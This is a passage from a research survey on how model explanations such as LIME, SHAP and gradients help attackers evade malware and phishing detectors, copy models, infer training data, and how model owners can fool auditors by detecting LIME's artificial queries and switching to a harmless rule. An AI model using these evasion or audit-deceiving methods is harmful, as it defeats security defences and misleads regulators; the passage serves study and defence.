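| What the attacker's model shared with the target | Success with explanations | Features changed | Success with random ranking | Features changed |
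|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and features | 37.7% | 3.5 | 36.4% | 4.1 |
| Features only | 34.4–35.1% | 3.8–3.9 | 11.5% | 3.6 |
| Some features, no training data | 34.0–34.4% | 3.9 | 0.1% | 7.9 |

When the attacker knew the training data and features, explanations raised his success rate by about one percentage point and reduced the changes he needed by less than one per file. When he knew least, nearly all of his success depended on them. Rosenberg and colleagues consider the last row the realistic case.

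The random baseline's results are odd, though. A random ranking doesn't depend on the attacker's training data, so it isn't obvious why its success rate fell from 36.4% to 11.5% when only the data changed. The attacker may also have used his model to choose new values for the features, which could explain the drop, but the guided attack lost only about 3 points under the same conditions. In the last row, the attacker's model used 50% of EMBER's features and shared 32% with the target, so the target used nearly two thirds of his features. That makes the random baseline's 0.1% success rate hard to explain. The guided attack's steady 34–38% is stronger evidence than its lead over random choice.

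Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that people who call for more interpretable classifiers should weigh the added vulnerability. Their experiment doesn't test whether interpretability adds vulnerability, because the target was equally interpretable in every condition and the attacker explained a model he had built himself. The results suggest that a target's owner can't stop this attack by keeping explanations secret.

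### Commercial antivirus engines

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Vulnerabilities of Malware Detectors with Explainability-Guided Evasion Attacks*, tried the same approach on commercial products. Their attacker has full knowledge of one Android malware detector and uses SHAP to find changes that should make apps look harmless. The researchers submitted the altered apps to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus engines, and used the 60 engines that were always available.

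They also tried a much simpler way to choose the changes, which only counts how often each feature occurs in harmless and malicious apps. Both versions of the attack changed 75 features.

| Apps submitted | Engines that flagged them, on average |
|---|---|
| Original malware | 33.69 of 60 |
| Altered using simple counts | 27.35 of 60 |
| Altered using SHAP | 23.31 of 60 |

Simple counts achieved about 61% of the reduction that SHAP did, and took about 10 seconds to compute, while the SHAP values took six hours. The paper's introduction gives a larger figure, saying that the altered apps bypassed an average of 36.69 engines, but this includes the 26.31 engines that had already missed the original malware.

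Even the drop of about ten engines may overstate the effect of changing features. Rebuilding an app produces a different file, and an engine that recognises known files might miss it for that reason alone. Both kinds of altered app were rebuilt, so the difference of about four engines between them is better evidence of what SHAP added.

Against the model it had explained, SHAP helped much more than simple counts did. Simple counts lowered the detection rate from 96.87% to 76.88%, while SHAP lowered it to 14.36%. Much of this advantage disappeared against the antivirus engines. Transfer between the researchers' own models varied. A random forest still detected 83.75% of the apps altered to fool a support vector machine with a flat decision boundary, while detection rates in the other pairings ranged from zero to 45.67%. Sun and colleagues attribute successful transfer to overlap between the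 models' most important features.

Sun and colleagues also combine SHAP values from the whole dataset into one list of changes to use on every app, whereas LIME explains a single decision. Someone who receives one LIME explanation has much less information than Sun and colleagues' attacker. In the hotel-review experiment, too, general word weights were the more useful kind of explanation for misleading BERT.

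### An attacker with full access

In *Explainability-Guided Adversarial Attacks on Transformer-Based Malware Detectors using Control Flow Graphs*, Wheeler, Aryal and Gupta (2026) gave the attacker complete access to the target. Their detector adapts RoBERTa, a neural language model, to read the names of functions that a Windows program calls. The attack uses integrated gradients to find names that count towards "malicious" and replaces them with meaningless ones, repeating the process for up to five rounds.

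They report success rates close to 100% for a detector trained on a small dataset and 94% for one trained on a larger dataset. These figures exclude programs in which the explanation showed no function name counting towards "malicious", because the method had nothing to change in them. Over all 2,500 programs in each trial, average success was 88–91% for the small dataset and 62–70% for the large one, depending on the number of rounds. With the large dataset, roughly a quarter to a third of the programs had no such function name.

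Wheeler and colleagues didn't compare the attack with replacing names at random, which might also have worked well because the detector used only 16 function calls from each program. An attacker with full access also already has the slopes from which integrated gradients computes its explanation, so he would learn little from a published one. The study shows that this detector is fragile but doesn't measure how much the explanations contributed to the attack, and it has even less bearing on LIME.

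### Phishing filters, text and network traffic

Some studies combine LIME with attacks on text classifiers but use it only to examine the results, not to choose which words to change. In *Analyzing the Impact of Adversarial Examples on Explainable Machine Learning*, Devabhakthini, Parida and colleagues (2023) attacked classifiers with standard tools that make changes such as misspelling words or replacing them with synonyms, then compared LIME's explanations before and after the attacks. In an example they reproduce from earlier work, replacing two words with near-synonyms changes a classifier's rating of a sentence from 100% positive to 100% negative.

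*Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection* (2026) also applies LIME to selected e-mails after the event. It tests two detectors, logistic regression and DistilBERT (a small neural language model), on 275 adversarial e-mails. Accuracy fell from about 99% on ordinary e-mails to about 64% for both detectors, but they still caught 87% and 91% of the phishing e-mails. Most of their mistakes were false alarms, as they correctly identified only 30% and 24% of the legitimate e-mails. Most of the lost accuracy would therefore not help an attacker who wants to get a phishing message through.

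In *Explainable AI-based Intrusion Detection System for Industry 5.0*, Khan, Ahmad and colleagues (2024) call explainability a "double-edged sword". Understanding a network intrusion detector's decisions helps security analysts but may also help intruders. It is uncertain how much LIME would help an intruder, because traffic measurements depend on one another and LIME's explainer for tabular data varies each one independently.

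### From a row of numbers to a working object

Amich and Eshete changed the rows of numbers that a detector computes from files, but they did not build altered programs. An attacker needs a file that produces the changed row and still does what he wants, and such a file may not exist.

Sun and colleagues call the two sides the feature space and the problem space. Moving between them is difficult partly because features depend on each other. Adding text to a program file, for example, also changes its size and the frequency of each byte value. Some of EMBER's features are also hashed, meaning that a formula assigns many possible names to a limited number of slots. The attacker may know which slot he wants to change without having a usable name that falls into it. And some features reflect what the malware needs to do, so he can't remove them without defeating its purpose.

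These limits can rule out most of the features in a ranking. For Windows programs, Sun and colleagues cite earlier work in which only 17 features could change without breaking the program, while the feature vector they used has 2,381 entries. On Android, they only added features, without changing the app's behaviour. One malicious app was still detected after the usual 75 changes and took 290 to get past the detector explained with SHAP.

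Two of the studies attacked LightGBM detectors trained on EMBER. Amich and Eshete's guided attack altered feature vectors and reduced accuracy to 27%. Rosenberg and colleagues altered actual files, and at most 38% of the malware evaded their detector. Part of the gap probably comes from the difficulty of changing real files, but the comparison isn't exact because the attacks also differed in what the attacker could see.

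CuckooTrace's features record what a program does when it runs, so an attacker would also have to make his malware actually perform the added actions. Sun and colleagues made additions that never run, and they acknowledge that a detector that watches the app's behaviour could still catch it. Wheeler and colleagues also did not build programs. They argue that doing so would be fairly simple with the original source code, but that changing many functions could break the program.

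LIME's weights don't reflect how hard a feature is to change. E-mail text is easier for an attacker to work with, because they can delete words from the message just as LIME's text explainer does. But they still have to keep the message persuasive to its recipient.

### Attacks that need no explanations

Explanations do not cause the vulnerability, because classifiers can be easy to evade without them. In Amich and Eshete's experiments, unguided changes accounted for most of the evasion. Attackers using simple counts got many apps past commercial antivirus engines, and NIST reports that recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

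Rosenberg and colleagues review other attacks of this kind, including Xu and colleagues' attack on PDF malware detectors, which generates many variants of a file and favours those with better scores. Anderson and colleagues trained a program to evade a detector by trial and error. It succeeded less than 25% of the time, compared with 37% for Rosenberg and colleagues' attack on the same dataset and classifier. This suggests explanations can help, although the two attacks also made different kinds of changes. Rosenberg and colleagues also cite research that attributes classifiers' vulnerability to evasion to patterns they learn from the data that are predictive but easy to disturb.

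Attacks that use explanations can't always be clearly separated from those that don't. Some attackers estimate the slope of the score by comparing the scores of neighbouring inputs, much as C-LIME does, so an attacker who can see scores may compute something very like an explanation as a routine part of the attack.

Pachl and colleagues say that explanations enhance these attacks, which fits the evidence better than saying that explanations cause the vulnerability. A good ranking can reduce the number of changes an attacker needs. In one of Sun and colleagues' case studies, an app could evade the support vector machine with or without SHAP, but it took 13 to 16 changes chosen with SHAP, compared with 62 chosen from simple counts.

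### What a published explanation would add

An attacker who receives a LIME explanation does not have to query the classifier to compute one. This matters most when the service charges for queries, limits them or monitors for unusual numbers of them, because otherwise the attacker could test the features one at a time. Fan and colleagues' results for malware families suggest that one explanation may also work for several inputs.

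The explanation also lists features that the classifier uses. *Explainable Machine Learning for Phishing Detection on Heterogeneous Datasets with MCP-Enabled Deployment* (2026) shows a LIME explanation for a classifier of web addresses. The strongest evidence of phishing is "SSLfinal_State ≤ 1.00", with a weight of about 0.38, followed by conditions on the form of the address, web traffic and subdomains. A phisher would learn that the classifier uses the site's security certificate and how much traffic it gets. But he would need to know how the developers coded these features to interpret "≤ 1.00", and he can't simply choose how many people visit his site.

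Knowing the exact features a classifier uses may not help an attacker much if they can already guess many of them. The success rate of Rosenberg and colleagues' guided attack fell by less than one percentage point when the attacker's model no longer used the same features as the target. However, Windows malware detectors tend to use similar features, so knowing the exact features could help more against an unusual classifier.

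The intervals in a LIME explanation normally reveal quartiles of the owner's reference table, which an outsider could otherwise only approximate. A table with 57 features has up to 171 quartiles, and an explanation of ten features shows at most 20 of them. Knowing these quartiles could help an attacker keep his altered values within the usual range, where they attract less attention, but it doesn't tell him where the classifier's score changes.

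A published explanation probably helps an attacker most when the classifier otherwise returns only labels. The explanation's weights can show which features matter even when no single change would alter the label. Without a published explanation, an attacker can try to get similar information by coding the labels as 0 and 1 and running LIME on them. This takes thousands of queries and fails if nearly all the samples get the same label.

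An attacker can also explain a model of his own, as Rosenberg and colleagues' attacker did with only labels from the target. A published explanation would describe the actual target, but his own model lets him generate as many explanations as he likes. An experiment could give the same attacker each source of explanations in turn, with the same limit on queries to the target. Neither Rosenberg and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues made that comparison, so a service can't tell from their success rates how much safer it would be if it stopped sending explanations.

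## Experiments in which explanations help copy a model or expose its data

Rosenberg and colleagues' attacker trained a malware detector on his own data and hoped that it resembled the target. In model extraction, the attacker trains the copy on the target's answers to get a closer match. If the copy is good, he can also test altered files on it without the owner seeing them. Each test on the real detector would leave a query in the owner's logs, where a long run of slightly altered files may look suspicious. With the copy, he needs to contact the target again only to submit the finished file.

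Of the 25 attacks in the 2026 review by Oksuz and colleagues, 13 copy a model. Researchers often judge a copy by its agreement with the target, which is the share of test inputs that both label the same way. High agreement doesn't guarantee successful evasion, because evasion attacks use unusual inputs, and a copy can match the target on nearly all ordinary inputs but miss a rule that applies only to unusual ones. The review excludes ordinary evasion attacks, so its figures don't show how often an input that fools the copy also fools the target.

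### AUTOLYCUS

*AUTOLYCUS* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2024) describes the clearest case of an attack that uses LIME's intervals. The target model returns a label and a LIME or SHAP explanation for each query. The attacker trains a copy on the labelled examples and uses the explanations to help choose which examples to query.

A random query usually falls far from the decision boundary, so the attacker could have guessed its label. With LIME, the attacker can use the weights to choose which features to vary and the interval edges to choose values to try. The resulting examples are more likely to include pairs that differ in one feature and have different labels, which are the most useful kind for training a copy.

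In *Poster*, an early account of the attack by Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, the attacker knows which values each feature can take and what kind of model the target is, so he can train a copy of the same kind. He doesn't know the model's parameters. He does best if he starts with at least one example of each class, and he can add any other data he has. Someone attacking a commercial spam filter would often have to guess both the kind of model and the features.

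On the Iris dataset, *AUTOLYCUS* reports copying a decision tree with 10 queries, compared with 246 and 361 for two earlier attacks. For a logistic regression, it reports 100 queries, compared with 644. The 2026 review places the 100-query result on a breast-cancer dataset. It says the earlier work gives no query count for that dataset, so there is no way to calculate the saving over equation solving, an attack that works out a model's weights from its scores.

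Iris is a very easy target. It contains four measurements for each of 150 flowers from three species. The tree in the poster had three leaves, so two cuts defined it. Both earlier attacks used more queries than there are flowers in the dataset. The dataset is also public, so anyone could train a similar tree without sending any queries.

The count of 10 also omits the model evaluations LIME needs to produce the explanations. With the library's default settings, each explanation takes 5,000 evaluations, so ten take 50,000. If the service provides the explanations, it runs these evaluations and the attacker sends only 10 requests. If the attacker had to run LIME himself, he would need about 200 times as many queries as the more query-efficient of the two earlier attacks. Oksuz and colleagues now ask researchers to say whether they are counting requests or evaluations.

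The poster also reports results with LIME on two larger datasets. One has 2,200 records of growing conditions for 22 crops. The target tree had 26 leaves and was 97.5% accurate. The copy agreed with it 90% of the time after the attacker had gathered half as much data as the target had trained on.

The other, German Credit, has 24 features for each of 1,000 loan applicants, and the target tree had 80 leaves. The attacker started with 50 applicants and sent an average of 209 queries. This raised the copy's accuracy from 58% to 63%, and the copy agreed with the target 70% of the time. According to the poster, an earlier attack needed 1,722 queries, about eight times as many, to make an exact copy.

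But 70% agreement is a weak result when there are only two possible answers. In German Credit, 700 of the 1,000 applicants are good risks, so a rule that approves everyone is right 70% of the time, more often than either the target (68.5%) or the copy. That rule might well agree with the target about as often as the copy did.

*AUTOLYCUS* reports weaker results on neural networks. According to the 2026 review, the attack also failed on images, because the weights of single pixels revealed too little, and it needed more varied starting data for complex trees. These limits matter for evasion, since many of the detectors in the previous experiments were neural networks or large collections of trees.

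The paper also tests two countermeasures that add noise, and neither stopped the copying. This is less surprising because the attacker uses the explanations to choose queries and trains the copy on the labels. Noise in an explanation may lead him to a less useful query, but the target still labels that query correctly. Noise would interfere more with a method that calculated the model's parameters directly from the explanation's weights.

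The paper's code and data have a "Reproduced" badge in the journal's record, which means that reviewers were able to repeat the results. The code is public, but it has many bugs and runtime problems, according to the notes in acoksuz's repository *AUTOLYCUS*.

### Interval edges are not decision boundaries

*AUTOLYCUS* treats the edges of LIME's intervals as decision boundaries of the target, but by default they are quartiles of the reference table. The paper doesn't specify which of LIME's documented interval options it used, and its description of the edges as "static sorted lists" would fit any of them. It probably used quartiles, since they are the default.

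The Iris dataset shows how the attack could succeed even if the edges are quartiles. Suppose the target separates one species from the others with a cut at a petal length of 2.45 cm. The nearest quartiles are 1.60 and 4.35 cm, and the label doesn't change at either. But it does change between them, so an attacker who has queried flowers of both lengths will have one example from each side of the cut. Tree-training programs usually put a cut halfway between such examples, which here would be at about 2.98 cm.

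The copy's cut is more than half a centimetre too high, but it agrees with the target's cut on all 150 flowers in Iris because none has a petal length between 1.9 and 3.0 cm. The two cuts would disagree on about 9% of petal lengths spread evenly over the range in the data, 1.0 to 6.9 cm. For this reason, Khouna and colleagues, whose attack on trees the 2026 review describes, test their copies on evenly spread inputs as well as ordinary ones.

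If the intervals were quartiles, the attacker learned from the labels where the boundary was. He used the weights to choose which features to vary, and the edges as realistic values spread across the data. He could have got similar values from any comparable dataset, so hiding the edges might not have slowed him down much.

The entropy option, which sets the edges with a decision tree, would have revealed more. Its first edge for petal length is 2.45 cm, and a target tree trained on the same flowers is likely to split at or near that value. The printed edge would then be close to a decision boundary, but only because two similar algorithms had processed the same data. An owner who chooses this option to make the explanations more meaningful may therefore also be publishing the model's approximate thresholds.

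The AUTOLYCUS experiments don't establish how much the edges contributed. Researchers could test this by repeating the attack with the same weights but with edges taken from an unrelated sample or picked at random.

Some other kinds of explanation do reveal boundaries. A counterfactual explanation is an altered version of the input that gets a different answer, such as "you would have received the loan with an income of 32,000". The closest such version lies on the boundary or just beyond it. Khouna and colleagues used these closest counterfactuals to make exact copies of decision trees and random forests, often with orders of magnitude fewer queries than an established attack that uses no explanations. Oksuz and colleagues point out that defences that look for unusually large numbers of queries become less convincing as such attacks improve.

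### Copying a model from its slopes

In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) studied services that explain a decision with the score's gradient, which is its slope for each input feature. A linear model's gradient is the same everywhere and consists of the model's coefficients, so one explanation reveals them all.

Their main theorem concerns a small neural network with one layer of h hidden units. Each unit outputs zero on one side of a flat boundary and rises in a straight line on the other. If the units' weights satisfy certain independence conditions, an attacker can recover the network with a number of gradient queries proportional to

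h log h

With labels alone, an attacker needs a number of queries at least proportional to d × h, where d is the number of features and h is the number of hidden units. Each hidden unit has d weights to discover. A label gives very little information about them, whereas a gradient contains d numbers, which is why the number of gradient queries needed doesn't depend on d.

Leaving out the constants, copying a network with 10 hidden units and 57 features takes about 23 queries with gradients and 570 with labels. With the 2,381 features of the Windows malware data, it still takes about 23 queries with gradients, but 23,810 with labels.

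Milli and colleagues also tested larger networks, for which they had no such guarantee. On handwritten digits, a copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries that returned gradients, or after 1,000 that returned only labels. The attacker needed fewer gradient queries because each one returned much more information. The gradient for a 784-pixel picture contains 784 numbers, so the attacker received 7,840 numbers from the 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 labels from the label queries.

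A LIME explanation gives less information about a model than a gradient does. In the earlier example of a linear filter that adds 0.02 per link, "links > 8" had a weight of +0.20. Someone who knew that LIME's samples averaged 12.5 links inside that interval and 2.5 in the other intervals could divide the weight by the difference, 10, and recover the coefficient of 0.02. The division would also reduce the sampling noise, from at most about 0.016 with 5,000 samples to 0.0016 per link. For a message with between 3 and 8 links, the weight was zero, so the explanation would give no information about the coefficient.

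An explanation also lists ten features by default, so an attacker would need at least six explanations to cover a linear filter with 57 features. If a service returns exact scores, the attacker wouldn't need explanations, because 58 well-chosen queries determine the 57 coefficients and the constant. Copying from explanations is easier if the owner turns off LIME's intervals, because the weights then estimate slopes.

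Smoothing or processing the gradients doesn't reliably prevent copying. The 2026 review describes MEGEX, an attack by Miura and colleagues on image classifiers. On one image dataset, MEGEX reached 81% accuracy after 2.5 million queries using raw gradients, while an attack without explanations needed 20 million. SmoothGrad and integrated gradients were less useful to the attacker on that dataset, but they also helped on two others. Even 2.5 million queries would be hard to send to a commercial service unnoticed.

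The review singles out a study by Yan and colleagues for isolating the effect of explanations better than most, because they trained copies by the same method with and without explanations. Explanations raised the copies' accuracy by 1.25 and 1.53 percentage points on two simple image datasets, and by 9.25 and 7.45 points on two harder ones. In later work, they found that part of the gain remained when the target released no explanations and the attacker derived his own.

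### What interval edges disclose about the training data

An owner may consider the training data more sensitive than the model. When LIME's reference table is the training data, every default explanation reveals some of its quartiles. "3.00 < links ≤ 8.00" means that a quarter of the training messages have between 3 and 8 links. "Free > 0.00" means that at least three quarters of them either don't contain the word "free" or contain it so rarely that its frequency rounds to zero. A patient user can collect all three quartiles of every feature that LIME lists by varying the inputs.

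These are facts about the whole table and are usually harmless to individuals, but a quartile can also be one person's exact value. When quartiles are calculated the usual way, the first quartile of a table with 4,601 rows is the 1,151st smallest value. The printed edge is therefore one e-mail's value, rounded to two decimal places, although it doesn't show which e-mail.

Repeated publication is riskier for small tables. Suppose LIME's reference table holds nine people's salaries, and the owner adds a tenth. If the median printed in the explanations goes up, anyone who knows who joined learns that this person earns more than the old median. In a table with thousands of rows, neighbouring values are normally so close together that one addition won't change the printed figure.

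The owner can also disclose confidential business information this way. For example, a competitor might be interested in the quartiles of transaction sizes in a bank's fraud data, even though the quartiles don't identify any customer.

### What a report reveals about the person it describes

A LIME explanation contains information about the input as well as the training data. Anyone who reads "Age ≤ 30" in a report learns that it is true of the account being explained. If the report lists ten features, each divided into quartiles, there are 4^10 possible combinations, or slightly more than a million. Fewer combinations occur because features are often correlated, but someone with a customer list could still use the intervals to narrow it down to a few people.

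SHAP values don't include feature ranges, so researchers have had to infer the features from the values themselves. The 2026 review reports that Luo and colleagues did this on services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. Their attacker requests explanations for his own inputs, learns how the values relate to the features, and uses that relationship to reconstruct features from another customer's report. Important features were generally easier to reconstruct. Toma and Kikuchi showed that an attacker can recover the whole input when the model is a linear regression and the Shapley values are exact.

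Leaving a sensitive feature out of the explanation may not protect it. Duddu and Boutet found that attackers could still infer hidden attributes from explanations because other features were correlated with those attributes. A LIME report can therefore reveal personal details, and limiting the number of queries does not prevent this once somebody has stolen or shared the report.

### Inferring who was in the training data

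In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. This alone can cause harm, for example by revealing that a person has an illness that everyone in the data had. The attack is possible because models often respond differently to records they were trained on than to new ones, especially when they have overfitted, or partly memorised their training data.

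Shokri and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations help an attacker infer whether a record was in the training data. Oksuz and colleagues report that raw gradients leaked membership in these experiments. The size and variance of the gradients depend on where the record lies relative to the decision boundary, so an attacker could often separate members from non-members by the explanation's variance alone. Using the entire explanation worked slightly better. Integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a score back through a network's layers, also leaked membership, but generally less. Leakage varied with the number of features, the number of classes and the degree of overfitting.

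The review doesn't list LIME among the methods in that study, and LIME with intervals should leak little through its weights. A training record and a slightly different, unseen record will usually share all their intervals and so get the same explanation, apart from noise. The weights also average scores over thousands of artificial rows, very few of which are close enough to the record for memorisation to affect their scores. The probability printed beside the weights could leak more, because it is the classifier's output for that exact record and may be higher for a record from the training data.

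Benhmida and colleagues tested 15 explanation methods on images, and their results are consistent with this argument. They found that leakage depended more on properties of the explanations, such as their sensitivity, than on the type of method. They also detected up to 74.9% more leakage with their attack than with earlier ones, so a method that looked safe in an older test may not be.

An attacker can also use LIME to test whether an image was in the training data without inferring this directly from LIME's weights. Liu and colleagues used seven methods, including LIME and SHAP, to rank the regions of an image, then altered those regions and measured how quickly the classifier lost confidence. On one dataset of photographs, their attack identified between 2.2% and 3.7% of the training images while mistaking only 0.1% of the other images for training images. A version that chose regions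 without any explanation also did much better than older attacks, so much of the improvement came from the repeated alterations.

Results for counterfactuals are just as uneven. Pawelczyk and colleagues measured how far each record was from its counterfactual, on the theory that members of the training set lie further from the decision boundary. For one combination of credit data and explanation method, they identified 5.13% of members at a false-alarm rate of 1%. In several other combinations, the attack did little better than guessing.

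## Experiments in which a model's owner deceives LIME

An attacker who uses LIME to evade or copy a model needs LIME's explanations to be roughly true, but an owner who wants to hide how the model makes decisions needs them to be false. For example, a regulator might run LIME on a lender's model to check whether the model relies on gender. The lender can't tamper with LIME, which runs on the regulator's computer, but it controls the model's output for every input that LIME tests.

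### How an owner can recognise LIME's queries

LIME draws each feature of its perturbed samples independently, so many of them look unlike any real record. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, plotted real records of criminal defendants together with LIME's samples, and the two groups were visibly different. They then used the difference to build a classifier with three parts:

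- a biased rule, which the owner wants to apply to real people
- a harmless rule, which the owner wants the auditor to see
- a random forest of 100 trees that estimates whether an incoming row is real or artificial, and so decides which rule answers

The model applies the biased rule to real applicants and defendants, and the harmless rule to LIME's samples. All but one of the rows LIME uses to build an explanation are artificial, so the explanation describes the harmless rule.

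The owner can prepare all this without contacting the auditor. He takes his own data, makes noisy copies of it the way LIME would, and trains the forest to tell the copies from the originals. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021), in *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception*, compare this to the scandal over diesel cars whose software recognised emissions tests and made the engine run cleaner only during them.

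LIME's ordinary errors come from noise or from a surrogate model that is too simple. When a model's owner deceives LIME, the surrogate may fit the model's answers very well, and the weights may hardly change between runs. With more samples, LIME would only describe the wrong rule more precisely.

### What happened on three datasets

Slack and colleagues used the COMPAS records of 6,172 defendants, the German Credit data on loan applicants, and Communities and Crime, which describes 1,994 US communities. For each dataset, they wrote a biased rule that used a single feature. The COMPAS rule labelled every African-American defendant high-risk and everyone else low-risk. The German Credit rule used only the applicant's gender, and the Communities and Crime rule used only the white share of a community's population.

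The harmless rules used decoy features. In COMPAS and in Communities and Crime, these were one or two random columns that the researchers had added. In German Credit, the decoy was the loan rate as a percentage of income.

LIME and SHAP both correctly ranked the sensitive feature first when they explained the biased rules alone. The table shows how often the attack moved that feature out of first place for the 10% of records held back for testing.

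| Dataset | Decoy features | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | one | 100% | 84% |
| COMPAS | two | nearly all | 67% |
| Communities and Crime | one | 100% | 100% |
| Communities and Crime | two | nearly all | 71% |
| German Credit | one | 91% | 85% |

For one defendant, the attack changed the weight LIME gave to race from −0.42 to 0.0, and the decoy's weight from 0.0 to 0.42. In general, the sensitive feature ranked second or third about as often as any irrelevant feature.

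The classifiers built to deceive LIME made the same decisions as the biased rules on every held-out record. Those built to deceive SHAP agreed with the biased rules on 75% to 91% of records, because the forest misclassified some real people as artificial rows and the classifiers applied the harmless rule to them. SHAP's samples are harder to recognise because they keep some of the real record's values and replace the others.

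Slack and colleagues claim in their introduction that neither LIME nor SHAP flagged the sensitive feature as important for any test record. Their SHAP results contradict this, because race still ranked first for a third of the COMPAS defendants when there were two decoys. They attribute SHAP's resistance to its rule that the values must add up to the difference between the prediction and an average prediction, which tends to spread credit over several features.

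### What the attack depends on

The forest has to be accurate for the deception to work. Slack and colleagues measured its accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed samples and false alarms. LIME kept identifying race until the forest was fairly accurate, but was very vulnerable once the F1 score passed 0.8. SHAP started to become vulnerable at about 0.45, but much more gradually, and only a very accurate forest kept race out of its explanations completely.

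The attack worked equally well when the researchers varied LIME's kernel width from 0.15√M to 0.95√M, where M is the number of features. Changing the distance measure didn't help against it either. This is expected, because the kernel only changes how much each sample counts, and the harmless rule classifies nearly all the samples.

Classifiers built to deceive LIME failed to deceive SHAP, and those built to deceive SHAP had mixed success against LIME. An owner therefore benefits from knowing which method the auditor will use.

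These experiments switched off LIME's intervals, which the library uses by default. Without intervals, LIME's noise can produce a negative number of previous offences, which is easy to spot. With intervals on, every value stays within the range of the reference table, so the samples should be harder to recognise. They would still contain impossible combinations of values, so the attack might well work, but the published success rates don't apply to explanations that use intervals, such as "3 < links ≤ 8".

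### Making the samples more realistic

If the attack works because LIME's samples look artificial, more realistic samples should weaken it. In *Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling* (2020), Saito, Capel and colleagues generated samples with CTGAN, a neural network that learns to imitate tabular data, and used a second network to discard the unconvincing ones. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja tried three other generators in a version of LIME they call gLIME. The one that worked best overall builds random trees from the data and uses them to generate new rows.

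The next table shows how often each method ranked the sensitive feature first. In the harder tests, the owner knew about the new generator and trained his forest on its output.

| Method | Samples the owner trained on | COMPAS | German Credit | Communities and Crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LIME | LIME's | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LIME with CTGAN and filter | LIME's | 99.9% | 60.8% | 7.0% |
| LIME with CTGAN and filter | CTGAN's | 84.3% | 28.8% | 6.2% |
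| gLIME with trees | LIME's | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| gLIME with trees | the trees' | 100% | 92% | 0% |

Both defences did well on COMPAS and badly on Communities and Crime. The latter has 100 features, many of which constrain one another (the shares of different ethnic groups, for instance, must add up to 100%). Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja suspect that their generators miss such constraints while the owner's forest learns them. Requiring the sensitive feature to rank first is a strict test, though. With CTGAN and the filter, the feature was among the top ten in 84% of explanations, compared with 9% for ordinary LIME, and an auditor who reads ten features would see it there.

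Realistic samples also make it harder for the owner to apply the biased rule to real people without exposing it to the auditor. On COMPAS, a forest trained on LIME's usual samples classified 98% of real defendants as real, so the biased rule applied to nearly all of them. A forest trained on the tree generator's samples classified only 54% as real, and the rest got the harmless rule. The owner can make the forest more likely to classify rows as real, but then more of the auditor's samples will also get the biased rule. In this experiment, that change brought the share of defendants who got the biased rule back up to 85%.

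The defence also requires the auditor to train the generator on realistic data. In the gLIME experiments, the generator learned from the same training set as the owner's forest. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja want the law to give inspectors access to the training data of sensitive models. Without that access, an auditor would have to find similar records elsewhere, and the results could be worse.

Explanations of honest models also change. For an ordinary random forest on COMPAS, gLIME's weights differed from LIME's by an average of 0.12 per feature, while the same change to SHAP moved its values by only 0.03. This difference doesn't mean gLIME's weights are worse, and Saito and colleagues found that their version scored about as well as LIME on a separate measure of explanation quality. But using samples that preserve correlations can put weight on a feature the model doesn't use. Race may therefore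 appear in the explanation of a model that ignores it, and the auditor could accuse an honest owner.

### Testing whether a classifier changes its behaviour

An auditor can also look for the switch itself. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, assume that the auditor sees only the classifier's labels and has a collection of real records. For every row that LIME submits, their method finds the 15 most similar real records and checks whether the classifier gave them the same label. The score is

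s = d_other / (d_other + d_same)

where d_same is the distance to the neighbours that share the row's label and d_other is the distance to those that don't. (When there are several, the method uses the farthest.) If the distances are 1 and 3, the row scores 0.75. Had the classifier given it the opposite label, it would score 0.25. A classifier that switches rules for artificial rows will often contradict the labels it gave to similar real records, which produces many low scores.

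The method then compares the scores of LIME's samples with those of real records the auditor has kept aside. The larger the gap between the two distributions, the more suspicious the classifier. These are the average gaps over ten trials:

| Dataset | Classifier without a switch | Classifier with a switch |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| German Credit | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.09 | 0.12 |

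Carmichael and Scheirer report that the method detected every attack without a false alarm when the threshold for LIME was between 0.11 and 0.12. They found this very narrow range by looking at the results. The averages varied by 0.01 to 0.02 between trials, so a single audit could easily fall on the wrong side of the threshold. The gap is clear within COMPAS, but a real auditor has one classifier from one owner and doesn't know what an honest version would have scored. The problem is much smaller with SHAP, where any threshold from 0 to 0.12 worked.

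An auditor can use the same scores to repair an explanation by discarding samples that score too low, drawing replacements and fitting the surrogate model to the samples that remain. On COMPAS, this returned race to the top of LIME's explanations. The repair worked less well against one of the two attacks on Communities and Crime. The sensitive feature ranked second more often but did not rank first more often, although the detection test still flagged the classifier.

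Detection takes a modest number of queries. The results became steady after about 1,000 artificial rows, and using only a tenth of the COMPAS data as reference records hardly reduced the method's accuracy. Repairing explanations takes more queries, because the auditor has to replace every discarded sample. Carmichael and Scheirer warn that real records may be expensive to collect, and that an auditor should send queries slowly to avoid raising the owner's suspicion. They also suggest mixing queries about different people, because an owner might notice a burst of similar rows and switch to the harmless rule for all of them.

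They didn't test an owner who cheats only some of the time, and they cite other work showing that occasional manipulation is hard to detect. They also ran LIME without intervals.

### Using more than one kind of explanation

A classifier built to deceive LIME failed to deceive SHAP, so an auditor might run both. In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) reproduced the COMPAS attack with nearly identical results, then combined the two methods by multiplying each feature's LIME weight by its SHAP value. The combination identified race reliably until the owner's forest reached an F1 score of about 0.75. Above that score, its reliability declined more gradually than LIME's.

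They acknowledge that they never tested it against a forest built to recognise both kinds of sample, which is what an informed owner would build. Multiplying the weights is also an odd choice, because if the attack has reduced LIME's weight for race to zero, the product is zero however large SHAP's weight is. An auditor who read the two lists side by side would at least see that they differed, though the two methods often give different results even when the owner isn't hiding anything.

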